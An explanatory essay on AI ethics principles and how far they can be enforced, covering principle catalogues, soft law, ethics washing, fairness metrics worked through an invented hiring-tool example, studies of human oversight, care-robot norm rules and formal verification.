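# Guarantees for reliable, humane and ethical AI, and how far they can be enforced

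## What the principles promise and what makes a promise enforceable

Much of the public discussion of artificial intelligence is about principles, which are short statements that AI should be fair, safe, transparent or respectful of human dignity. Governments, companies, universities, professional societies and international bodies began to publish many such statements around 2016, as machine-learning software began to be used in decisions about credit, medical care, policing and employment. Almost none of these statements are law, so a company that ignores one may lose some goodwill, but usually no regulator can fine it for that alone and no court will order it to stop.

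For example, a software vendor might sell employers a program that scores job applications and passes the top tenth to a recruiter. Everyone involved agrees that the program should be fair, and the vendor and the employer can both say so publicly, but this doesn't help a qualified applicant whom the program rejects for a bad reason. Whether she can do anything about it depends on questions that the word "fair" leaves open: what counts as fair scoring, who owes it to her, how she would find out that she didn't get it, and what happens once she does.

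### The catalogues

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI to find out whether the bodies issuing them agreed with one another, and identified eleven principles. Companies had issued 19 of the documents, government agencies 18, and inter-governmental or supranational bodies 8. Most of the rest came from universities, non-profits and professional associations. The United States (20) and the United Kingdom (14) accounted for more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country had produced its own.

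| Principle | Documents, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appears in all 84, though five appear in more than half. This overlap overstates the agreement, because each principle covers many different demands. "Justice and fairness" includes freedom from bias, diversity, access to the benefits of AI, the right to appeal and the right to redress. On transparency, some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose the system's limitations, the laws that apply to it or its funding. Companies mostly proposed technical solutions, while data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed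 audits. Some demands also conflict. Larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with giving people control over their own data. Jobin and colleagues also found it unclear who should enforce the principles.

A few catalogues have more official standing than the others. A High-Level Expert Group appointed by the European Commission presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019) in April 2019, after more than 500 comments on a draft. The group proposed four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can get an account of how a system reaches its results. Mittelstadt (2019) points out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that such lists closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. The guidelines also contain seven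 requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. In July 2020 the group added a checklist that developers and users of AI can use to assess themselves. The guidelines are not binding, although the drafters of the EU's AI Act later drew on the seven requirements.

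The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) a month later and revised it in 2023 and 2024. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. By May 2024 the Recommendation had 47 adherents, including the EU, according to the OECD (2024). The OECD describes its Recommendations as political commitments that are not legally binding, and it expects adherents to do their best to follow them.

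UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has the widest membership. All 193 member states adopted its text in 2021, and human rights and dignity are its cornerstone, according to the New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* reports that the text explicitly bans the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. But the member states had asked UNESCO in 2019 for an instrument "in the form of a recommendation", so states may choose whether to enact these bans.

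### Reliable, social, responsible, humane, ethical

Together, the catalogues promise AI that is reliable, social, responsible, humane and ethical. Some of these words are much more specific than others.

Of the three terms, *reliable* is the closest to an engineering term. A reliable system gives accurate and reproducible results, resists attack and has a fallback for when something goes wrong. The OECD adds that it should keep functioning properly under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. A reliable hiring tool, for example, gives the same application the same score every time and does not rank an applicant last because her CV is a scanned image.

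A *social* system is also good for people who never use it. The EU group includes future generations and the environment under this heading, and the OECD includes the reduction of inequalities. Suppose every employer in a city buys the same hiring tool, and the tool marks down gaps in employment. Each employer loses only a few good candidates, but people who took three years off to look after a parent are shut out of the whole local labour market. No test of a single employer's results would reveal this.

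*Responsible* describes people more than software, because it means that somebody answers for what the system does. Jobin and colleagues found that the word was widely used but almost never defined. Some issuers placed responsibility on developers, others on designers, "institutions" or "industry", and they disagreed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable in the way a person is. Until somebody settles who is responsible, the hiring tool's vendor and the employer can blame each other, citing the employer's settings or the vendor's model.

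A *humane* system treats people as people, which the catalogues cover under dignity, autonomy and human oversight. Jobin and colleagues found no definition of dignity in any of them, apart from the remark that humans have it and robots do not. Still, the issuers link it to recognisable practices, such as sparing people automated classification and telling them when they are dealing with a machine. For the applicant, humane treatment would mean knowing that a program scored her and being able to reach a recruiter with the authority to overturn the score.

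*Ethical* is the umbrella term and the vaguest. The EU group distinguishes it from "lawful" and "robust", so a system could comply with every statute, work perfectly and still fail to be ethical. People could dispute exactly how it had failed. Mittelstadt uses a term from philosophy, calling concepts like fairness and dignity "essentially contested" because reasonable people understand them in conflicting ways and derive conflicting demands from them.

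### From a principle to a guarantee

Several stages separate an adjective such as "fair" from a binding obligation, and it helps to name each one. A *principle* is a general statement of what AI should be or respect, such as "hiring software should be fair". It does not say what anyone must do. A *requirement* restates the principle so that a given system either meets it or fails it. For example, a hiring tool might be required to shortlist women at no less than nine-tenths of the rate for men, among applicants who hold the necessary licence. (The figure is invented, and choosing a real one is hard.) By this standard, several of the EU group's seven "requirements" are still principles, since an instruction to avoid unfair bias gives no test that a system could pass or fail.

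A requirement becomes an *obligation* when a law, contract or licence binds a named person or body to meet it, as when a vendor agrees to it in the sales contract. A *guarantee* is an assurance that the system will meet the requirement. It may rest on proof, on evidence such as test results from past applications, or on someone's liability if the system falls short.

Most of what the catalogues contain is *soft law*. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, define it as a programme that creates substantial expectations which the government cannot directly enforce. It includes principles, private standards, professional codes, certification schemes and voluntary moratoria.

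### Six questions for any guarantee

Anyone who has to judge a guarantee, or draft one, can put six questions to it:

1. Who owes it?
2. What exactly do they owe?
3. What would show a breach?
4. Who may inspect that evidence?
5. What follows a breach?
6. Who can set enforcement in motion?

The consequences of a breach are distinct from the power to trigger them. A statute may provide for enormous fines that only one understaffed regulator can impose, which leaves the injured person with no way to trigger the penalty.

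The OECD's principle on accountability begins, "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems". The OECD defines AI actors as everyone who plays an active role in a system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate it. For the hiring tool, that would be the vendor, the employer and perhaps the contractor who cleaned the training data. Each would be accountable according to their role, but the OECD gives no rule for dividing responsibility among them. The principle does not strictly oblige any of them to do anything, because the OECD only recommends that governments promote the principles and calls on AI actors to do the same. The OECD also leaves open what "proper functioning" means, for a hiring tool or any other system.

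The text does better on evidence. Under a further clause, AI actors should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can analyse the system's outputs and respond to inquiries. A vendor that followed the clause would hold records that could reveal a breach. But the clause doesn't specify whose inquiries, and neither the applicant nor a regulator gains a right to see the records. There is no sanction for a breach, and nobody can start proceedings over one. An OECD committee does report to the organisation's Council on the Recommendation's progress, but up to ten years can pass between reports.

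A text for 47 adherents with different legal systems could hardly be much more exact, and the OECD meant it as a guide for governments' own policies. A contract can be far more specific. An employer's lawyer might write that the vendor will keep every applicant's score for three years, will let an auditor of the employer's choosing check the shortlisting rates each quarter, and will refund the year's fee if the rate for women falls below nine-tenths of the rate for men. That clause answers all six questions. The employer can enforce it, but a rejected applicant is not a party to the contract and may never hear of it.

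### Why principles do better in medicine

Principles have worked fairly well in medicine, and lists of AI principles get some of their credibility from resembling the medical ones. Mittelstadt argues that this success will not carry over to AI development because it lacks four supports that medicine has.

One difference between medicine and AI development is that medicine has a common aim. Doctor and patient both ultimately want the patient to be healthy, and the law and professional codes turn that aim into a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the client's interests first. The vendor of a hiring tool, by contrast, answers to its shareholders and sells to employers, while the job applicant, whose position is most like the patient's, is nobody's client. Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals and drug companies also face commercial pressure, but argues that strict regulation stops profit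 from overriding the patient's health.

Medicine also has a long professional history. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 was a response to the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses in the United States. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847 and has grown into a detailed body of opinions and norms. Computing has codes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the engineers' association IEEE, but Mittelstadt finds them short, theoretical and lacking in specific advice. Developers come from many disciplines, work in large teams and may never see how their choices affect people.

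His point about translating principles into practice is perhaps the deepest of the four. Hospital staff rarely reason directly from "beneficence", because ethics committees, licensing boards, precedents and institutional policies have already turned the principle into working rules. AI development has no proven equivalent, and each step from principle to design requirement involves a new choice that needs its own justification. Agreement on a principle therefore does not justify the requirements derived from it. People who all agree that hiring should be fair can still disagree about the nine-tenths figure. Techniques such as value-sensitive design, which bring ethical questions and affected people into the development process, exist mainly in universities. With these techniques, it is also hard to show how far the finished product reflects the values considered during development.

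The remaining gap is accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit and lose her licence. The ACM can expel a member, but the expelled member can keep working, because in most countries nobody needs a licence to write software.

Mittelstadt proposes five remedies:

- Ethics initiatives should spell out how they expect to have an effect, with binding accountability structures, documentation of models and datasets, and independent audits.
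- Researchers should get access to commercial development, so that they can build up precedents from real cases.
- Developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, might need a licence.
- AI ethics should scrutinise organisations and business models as well as individual engineers.
- Ethics should remain a process of argument, and nobody should expect a technical fix to end it.

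The diagnosis is mostly persuasive, though the four gaps are not equally hard to close. A statute cannot give a technology with thousands of uses a single shared purpose, but it can create accountability, and the EU has since passed a general law on AI. Liability does not depend on belonging to an old profession either. Courts hold car makers liable for defective brakes even though car makers owe their customers no fiduciary loyalty. Unless the licence attaches to the company, the licensing proposal is hard to reconcile with Mittelstadt's own observation that faults in AI systems can rarely be traced to one team member.

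### The charge of ethics washing

Hagendorff (2019) is harsher in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, which compares 21 major guidelines ranging in length from Microsoft's 75 words to the IEEE's more than 108,000. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of them. He observes that engineers have or can develop technical fixes for these topics, such as software that measures bias. Topics without such a fix were scarce. Two guidelines covered protection for whistleblowers, and one covered the hidden costs of AI, such as energy use and low-paid data labelling. Only the Montréal Declaration, a Canadian university's text, dealt with democratic control of AI. A vendor could satisfy most of such a list by running a bias-measuring toolkit on its hiring software, without ever considering whether an employer ought to rank people by software at all.

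Hagendorff thinks companies like ethics *because* it has no means of enforcement. Guidelines, membership of industry associations and ethical language in public relations suggest to legislators that the industry can govern itself, and they calm critics while the criticised practices continue. Critics call this "ethics washing", after "greenwashing". A company displays ethical commitments to improve its reputation or put off regulation, but carries on as before.

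This claim about motive is hard to prove, and Hagendorff offers little direct evidence of what companies intended. Of the 84 documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed, public bodies issued about as many as the private sector did, which fits poorly with an explanation based on industry alone. But the problem exists whatever the motive. Mittelstadt notes that a developer gives up nothing by signing a code without enforceable obligations and can gain trust immediately. Sincere and cynical vendors would both sign, so an employer choosing between hiring tools learns nothing from the signature.

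### Whether a code changes what developers do

A code that nobody enforces might still work by reminding people of what they already believe. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half (49 professionals and 29 students) read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, saw a short version of it and had a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. For each of 11 vignettes, most of them adapted from dilemmas that programmers had posted online, everyone chose one of two courses of action or said they were unsure.

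Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any of the 11 vignettes, among either the professionals or the students. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software cut a diesel car's pollution only while regulators were testing it. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

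Hagendorff concludes from the experiment that ethical codes have almost no effect, but the experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. With about fifty professionals in each group, a test like this would often miss a shift of twenty percentage points. McNamara and colleagues list the sample size as a limitation, and also that they measured what people said they would do, with only two actions to choose from. The control group had also been told that ethics mattered at the company, so the comparison measures only what the text of a code adds to a general exhortation. The imaginary company also attached no penalties to any action.

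Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical choices when a code was present, while others found no difference. A meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites may reconcile these results. It found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. If that is right, one would expect the kind of code that McNamara and colleagues tested to have no effect.

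The researchers also found a more hopeful result when they let participants say, after the vignettes, whether they had recognised any news stories. Nineteen of the students named the Volkswagen affair, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. The researchers did not randomly assign students to know the story, so those who knew it may simply have been more conscientious. Still, the result suggests that remembering a case with consequences may influence a developer more than a list of principles does.

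### Soft law and the case for it

Gutierrez and Marchant searched for every soft-law programme on AI published between 2001 and 2019 and found 634, about 90% of them from the last three years of that period. The public sector created 36%. The project's later essay, *Soft law 2.0*, counts 344 recommendations or strategies and 158 sets of principles, compared with 60 standards and 16 certification or voluntary schemes. Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) reports the same finding, stating that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that the programme would deliver on its promise.

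The researchers defined enforcement broadly. They counted third-party verification, but also staff training, a budget or an internal "champion" for the issue, none of which would help a rejected applicant. The share of programmes with enforcement in any strict sense must therefore be lower than 30%. However, the database covers only what organisations made public, and some may have had internal procedures that they never described.

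Marchant nevertheless defends soft law, mainly because technology moves faster than legislation, a mismatch that specialists call the pacing problem. He recalls people insisting in the mid-2000s that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but in 2021 the United States still had no statute specific to it. Any organisation can start a soft-law programme, amend it when circumstances change and drop it if it fails, and the programme can apply across borders from the first day.

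He also argues that soft law can be enforced. The leading scientific journals require stem cell researchers to show that they followed agreed standards, and researchers comply because they need to publish. This arrangement does rather well on the six questions, since researchers must meet a written standard, and editors inspect the evidence and reject papers that fall short. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores the guidelines in its field. Courts can treat well-established principles as the measure of reasonable care and hold a company liable for damage caused by ignoring them. Companies may also comply to keep formal regulation away, as video game publishers did when they set up their own age ratings. *Soft law 2.0* proposes that whoever writes a programme should build in such incentives and mechanisms from the start, and warns that programmes without them can look like tools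 for "ethic-washing".

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only statutes bind, but it applies less widely than it first appears to. The journals succeed because they control publication, which every researcher wants. Most of the other indirect routes depend on hard law. For the hiring tool, the nearest equivalent to a journal might be the employer's insurer, which could insist on a yearly audit before covering discrimination claims, but it would have a reason to do so only because discrimination law already lets applicants sue. Courts can use a voluntary standard to fill out a duty of care that the law has already imposed, and an industry regulates itself to forestall a legislature only if it believes the legislature might act. Marchant concedes that AI is a difficult case for a related reason: guidelines work best where following them serves each company's own interest, and some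 of the most important ones, such as not manipulating people, would cost companies money.

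## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be tested

An insurer that made cover depend on a yearly audit of the hiring tool would have to tell the auditor what to look for. A court would also need to know what to look for before it could find a breach. Turning "fair" or "humane" into a requirement that an auditor or a court could check takes five steps.

### From a complaint to a number

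A drafter starts by naming the harm, because different harms need different data to test. "Unfair scoring" could mean that the tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, or that it marks down people who took time off to look after a parent.

The next step is to choose a measure, a quantity that gets worse as the harm does and that someone can calculate from the records. Often the records don't exist. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking job seekers for their gender in 2021 so that its recruiters could not take it into account. When Kaya and Bogers later set out to measure gender bias on the portal in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), they had to infer gender from first names for over a third of the CVs, and more than a fifth remained unclassified.

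The drafter then sets a threshold, the value at which the system fails, and ideally says what happens after a failure. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, proposes thresholds for every stage from data collection to monitoring after release, each with a trigger, a route for escalating the failure and a record for auditors. The design is still untested, but Catapang sensibly fixes the criteria for success in advance, because anyone who sets a threshold after seeing the results can choose one that the system passes.

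A requirement also needs to specify the conditions of use, such as the jobs, the applicants, the software version and the employer's cut-off score. A tool that treats applicants evenly for warehouse jobs may not do so for nursing jobs, and moving the cut-off from the top half of applicants to the top tenth can change every figure in the test results.

Finally, someone should write down who made these choices and why. Kaya and Bogers, for example, based their measure on earlier interviews with job seekers, recruiters and companies. With such a record, a rejected applicant who thinks it is the wrong measure at least knows whose reasoning to dispute.

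### The hiring tool in figures

In an example with invented figures, 1,000 people apply for jobs through the hiring tool, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The vendor defines the harm as treating equally qualified people differently and chooses to measure it by error rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 120 |
| Qualified applicants accepted | 240 (80%) | 96 (80%) |
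| Unqualified applicants accepted | 60 (20%) | 56 (20%) |
| All applicants accepted | 300 (50%) | 152 (38%) |
| Share of those accepted who are qualified | 80% | about 63% |

The tool is fair by the vendor's measure because, in both groups, a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of acceptance and an unqualified one has a 20% chance.

A lawyer for group B might compare selection rates instead. Demographic parity requires these to be equal, but here they are 50% and 38%, a ratio of 0.76. That fails the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guidelines that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Kaya and Bogers caution that the rule reflects American practice and may not suit the EU.

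On the shortlist, four in five people from group A are qualified, but fewer than two in three from group B are, so an "accept" is weaker evidence that a candidate from group B is qualified. Predictive parity requires these proportions to be equal. The tool therefore has equal error rates but fails both of the other measures.

Better engineering would not necessarily remove the conflict. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no test:

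share of unqualified accepted = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × share of qualified accepted

Here p is the share of the group that is qualified, and v is the share of those accepted who are qualified. The formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A and 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.8, also about 0.2, for group B. If p differs between the groups, an imperfect test that accepts at least some qualified people cannot have the same v and the same acceptance rates for qualified and unqualified people in both groups.

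If the vendor raises v to 80% in group B while still accepting 96 qualified people, it can accept only 24 unqualified people, or 8.6% of those in the group, compared with 20% in group A. The selection rate for group B then falls to 30%, and the ratio of selection rates falls from 0.76 to 0.6. Equalising selection rates at 50% would instead lower v in group B, because the tool would have to accept 200 people from that group, of whom at most 120 could be qualified.

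Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three requirements: a given score should correspond to the same chance of being qualified in both groups, qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people. A score can meet all three only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or the score predicts perfectly. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those conditions nearly holds.

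Both results assume we know who is qualified. In hiring, that is often the real dispute, because an employer sees how people perform only if it hires them, and "qualified" may include things like an unbroken career that have little to do with the work. Someone who trusts the figures of 50% and 30% has a good reason to prefer equal error rates, while someone who thinks past discrimination produced the gap will see equal error rates as preserving it. Mathematics can't settle which of them is right.

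EU discrimination law leaves much of the choice of measure to judges, although a legislature could make that choice itself. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, reviews the case law and finds that courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disparity matters and what evidence counts. An employer can try to justify a disparity as a proportionate way of reaching a legitimate aim. The paper concludes that software cannot fully automate this kind of judgement, but recommends giving judges a standard statistic as evidence. The statistic compares groups after allowing for a legitimate factor, such as holding a licence. In the example, the disparity would disappear if a court accepted the vendor's definition of "qualified" as that factor; otherwise, the ratio of 0.76 would need another explanation.

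### Whether a human reviewer makes a system humane

Human oversight is a common way of making "humane" concrete, and the EU's AI Act makes it a legal requirement for high-risk systems. A simple version is easy to test. For example, a contract could require a recruiter to confirm every rejection, and compliance could be checked in the log. But she could meet that requirement while confirming several hundred rejections an hour, which is too fast to review each one properly.

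*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and found this sort of weakness in many of them. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, a rule an agency can avoid by adding a human in a nominal role. Fourteen stressed officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

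Green mainly objects that overseers often can't do what the policies require. People tend to defer to automated advice, and when they do override it, they often make the outcome worse. London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. Green does cite a contrary case, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also argues that ineffective oversight is harmful because it makes a bad algorithm look acceptable and shifts the blame to junior staff. He would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before starting.

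Later experiments on hiring mostly support him. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire, or lend to, from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a trust game, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the professionals decided alone, another third were advised by a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest were advised by a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

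The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. Professionals deciding alone had favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The AI changed the overall result through a weak influence rather than blind obedience, since even when its grades clearly differed, people chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time.

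*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect. Its 528 participants completed 1,526 résumé-screening scenarios covering 16 occupations, with four minutes to choose three of five candidates. They picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or even-handed advice. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the five candidates were two white men, two Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and one candidate who lacked the qualifications. Anyone who ruled out the unqualified candidate had to choose three of the four evenly matched ones, so the shortlist always favoured one group and the AI needed to influence only one of the three places. The experiment is good evidence that advice settles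 close calls, but weaker evidence that reviewers would let a biased tool reject a plainly better candidate.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research in the field as either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. Kaya and Bogers, by contrast, used records of 58,765 real vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled over 27 months. The recruiters could view or skip an AI's list of recommended candidates before searching the database themselves. Candidates' names, photographs and gender were hidden throughout.

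| Who chose the candidates | Women's contact rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (hypothetical: contacting its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list and then searched | 0.85 |

Kaya and Bogers see this as evidence that human oversight can reduce bias, but their breakdown of the last row suggests a narrower conclusion. The ratio was 0.79 among candidates whom recruiters picked from the AI's list, which was better than the AI alone but no better than recruiters without it. It was 0.88 among candidates the recruiters found afterwards in their own searches. The improvement over unaided recruiting therefore came from those searches, which a duty only to approve or reject the AI's choices would not require.

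The comparison was also not randomised, because recruiters decided which lists to skip, partly by how hard the vacancy looked and its industry. The ratios use all the CVs online as their baseline, so they also reflect differences in who was suited to the jobs. Kaya works at Jobindex.

A better requirement would test what the reviewer achieves. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. Overseers need the right information, and they have to notice and interpret the signs of trouble. They also need the authority and skill to act, and a remedy that is feasible at the time. For the hiring tool, a contract on these lines might say:

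> Each quarter the employer will mix 50 applications with known scoring errors into 500 correctly scored ones. Reviewers must correct at least 40 of the errors and change no more than 25 of the correct scores. They will have each full application, at least five minutes to review it, and authority to change its score without approval.

These numbers are invented too, but a recruiter who confirms everything or reverses everything would fail this test. If no recruiter can pass it, Green's objection applies to the employer's own office, and the employer can no longer offer the review as a safeguard. The contract should also name the reviewer responsible for each application. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring case, they found a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility.

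### Rules for particular moments

Error rates describe how a system treats many people, but humane treatment often depends on what a machine does at a particular moment. Researchers working on care robots write requirements for these moments as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. A rule has the form "*when* something happens, *then* do this, *unless* a condition holds, in which case do that".

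Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, set out five stages for producing these rules. Developers list what the machine can sense and do, write rules with users, lawyers and ethicists, check the rules for conflicts, build them into the machine and verify that it complies. Failure at any stage can stop deployment. One of their rules, for a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home, amounts to this:

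> *When* someone is lying on the floor, *then* call emergency support within four minutes, *unless* the person does not assent, in which case do not call during those four minutes.

The exception is meant to protect autonomy. A robot can't detect autonomy, so the drafters use assent as a stand-in, which the robot can check by voice recognition. The robot calls for help if the person says yes and waits if she says no. But an unconscious person doesn't assent either, so the rule, read literally, forbids the call when she needs it most. Software that checks the rules as a set flagged this one as too restrictive for the robot's purpose.

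Another check found a conflict with the rule for fires, which requires the robot to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounds just after the person has refused help, the robot cannot obey both this rule and the ban on calling. Shortening the ban to one minute would resolve this. Plain wording can also be ambiguous. "Open the curtains unless the user is undressed" might mean that the robot must keep them closed when she is undressed, or only that it need not open them. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) therefore replaces "unless" with an explicit chain of "if", "then" and "else".

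Even a consistent set of rules has no effect until something makes the robot follow it. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) proposes an enforcer, a separate program that works alongside the robot while it runs. The enforcer reads the sensor data, works out which rules apply and sends the robot an instruction that overrides its existing plan. The researchers tested it with nine rules written for a robot that coaches diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. The enforcer gave the expected instruction in all 750 simulated cases, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds.

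This is strong evidence that the enforcer follows its rules, at least when the sensor readings are right, since the simulation supplied them. It doesn't show whether the rules are good. Under one rule, the robot encourages a patient who has done fewer repetitions than expected. If it has already encouraged her, it asks what she would like to do, and if she also has physical problems from the exercises, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. A patient in pain would therefore be encouraged before a nurse was alerted. The researchers chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and leave severe problems to the robot's other software. They also acknowledge that the enforcer gives no protection in situations the rules don't cover.

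The form would suit parts of the hiring tool. For example, when the tool scores an applicant below the cut-off, it must hold the rejection for a recruiter, unless the applicant lacks a licence that the law requires, in which case it must tell her which one. An auditor could check every case against that rule.

### Why "social" resists a test

A *social* requirement is harder to write because the harm can come from many employers using the same tool, as with the carers shut out of a local labour market. In the figures above, the hiring tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. Suppose five local employers use different tools that each have this error rate and make mistakes independently. A qualified person who applies to all five has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If all five use the same tool with the same settings, and it scores her the same way each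 time, that chance is 1 in 5. Each employer's own tests would show the same 20% error rate in both cases.

The measure therefore has to cover the whole market, as would the share of qualified applicants whom every local employer rejects. No single employer has that data or could correct the problem alone. A vendor with many customers might have the data, but not if the employers use different products trained on similar records. A regulator could collect the figures but would still have to decide which company had breached a duty when every system had passed its own test. Until someone answers that question, "social" can guide public policy but is hard to make one company's obligation.

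### What measuring leaves out

Some people object that measuring a value narrows it, and the examples support them. In one, respect for a person's autonomy was reduced to a voice-recognition result. In another, a vendor required to reach a selection ratio of 0.8 could do so by accepting eight more people from group B, drawn at random from the 248 whom the tool had rejected. Only 24 of the 248 are qualified, so on average fewer than one of the eight would be. The tool would pass without treating qualified people in group B noticeably better.

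Leaving the duty unmeasured doesn't protect the value either. Suppose the contract says only that the tool "shall be fair", and the employer complains about the ratio of 0.76. The vendor can truthfully reply that its error rates are equal. If the figures had been reversed, it could have pointed to the selection rates instead. A vague duty lets whoever has the data choose the measure after seeing the results, and rejected applicants almost never have the data.

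The objection is a good reason to keep the duty alongside the number. A contract can keep the general promise of fairness and add a threshold as a minimum, so that missing the threshold proves a breach but meeting it does not prove compliance. The vendor that added eight people at random would still have to justify how it chose them. Vendors will dislike this because they could pass every agreed test and still face a claim, and they may charge more for accepting that risk.

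## Showing that a system meets the requirement

Once a contract sets a threshold for the hiring tool, the vendor has to show that the tool meets it. The table lists the main technical ways to do this, roughly from strongest to weakest. They differ mainly in how much a buyer has to assume about the world before relying on them.

| Guarantee | What it assures | Main assumption | Where it works today |
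|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A stated property holds in every case | The property and the model of the surroundings are right | Critical software components, small neural networks |
| Differential privacy | One person's record barely affects what a system releases | "One record" covers what the person wants to hide | National statistics, language models with about a billion parameters |
| Certified robustness | Small changes to an input leave the result alone | The changes that matter are small in the sense measured | Mainly image classifiers |
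| Conformal prediction | A set of answers includes the right one at a chosen rate | Future cases resemble past ones | Models of any size |
| Testing | The failure rate is below some limit | Use resembles the test | Models of any size |

### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a written specification. For example, a specification might require that two applicants whose applications differ only in the gender field always get the same score. A tester could try a million such pairs and still miss one that breaks the rule. A verifier can prove from the code that the gender field cannot affect the score, whatever the rest of the application contains. The program might still infer gender from a first name or a women's football club, because the specification doesn't cover those.

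The best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, and assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that verified components such as seL4 later withstood sustained attempts to hack real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann adds that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with a system's size.

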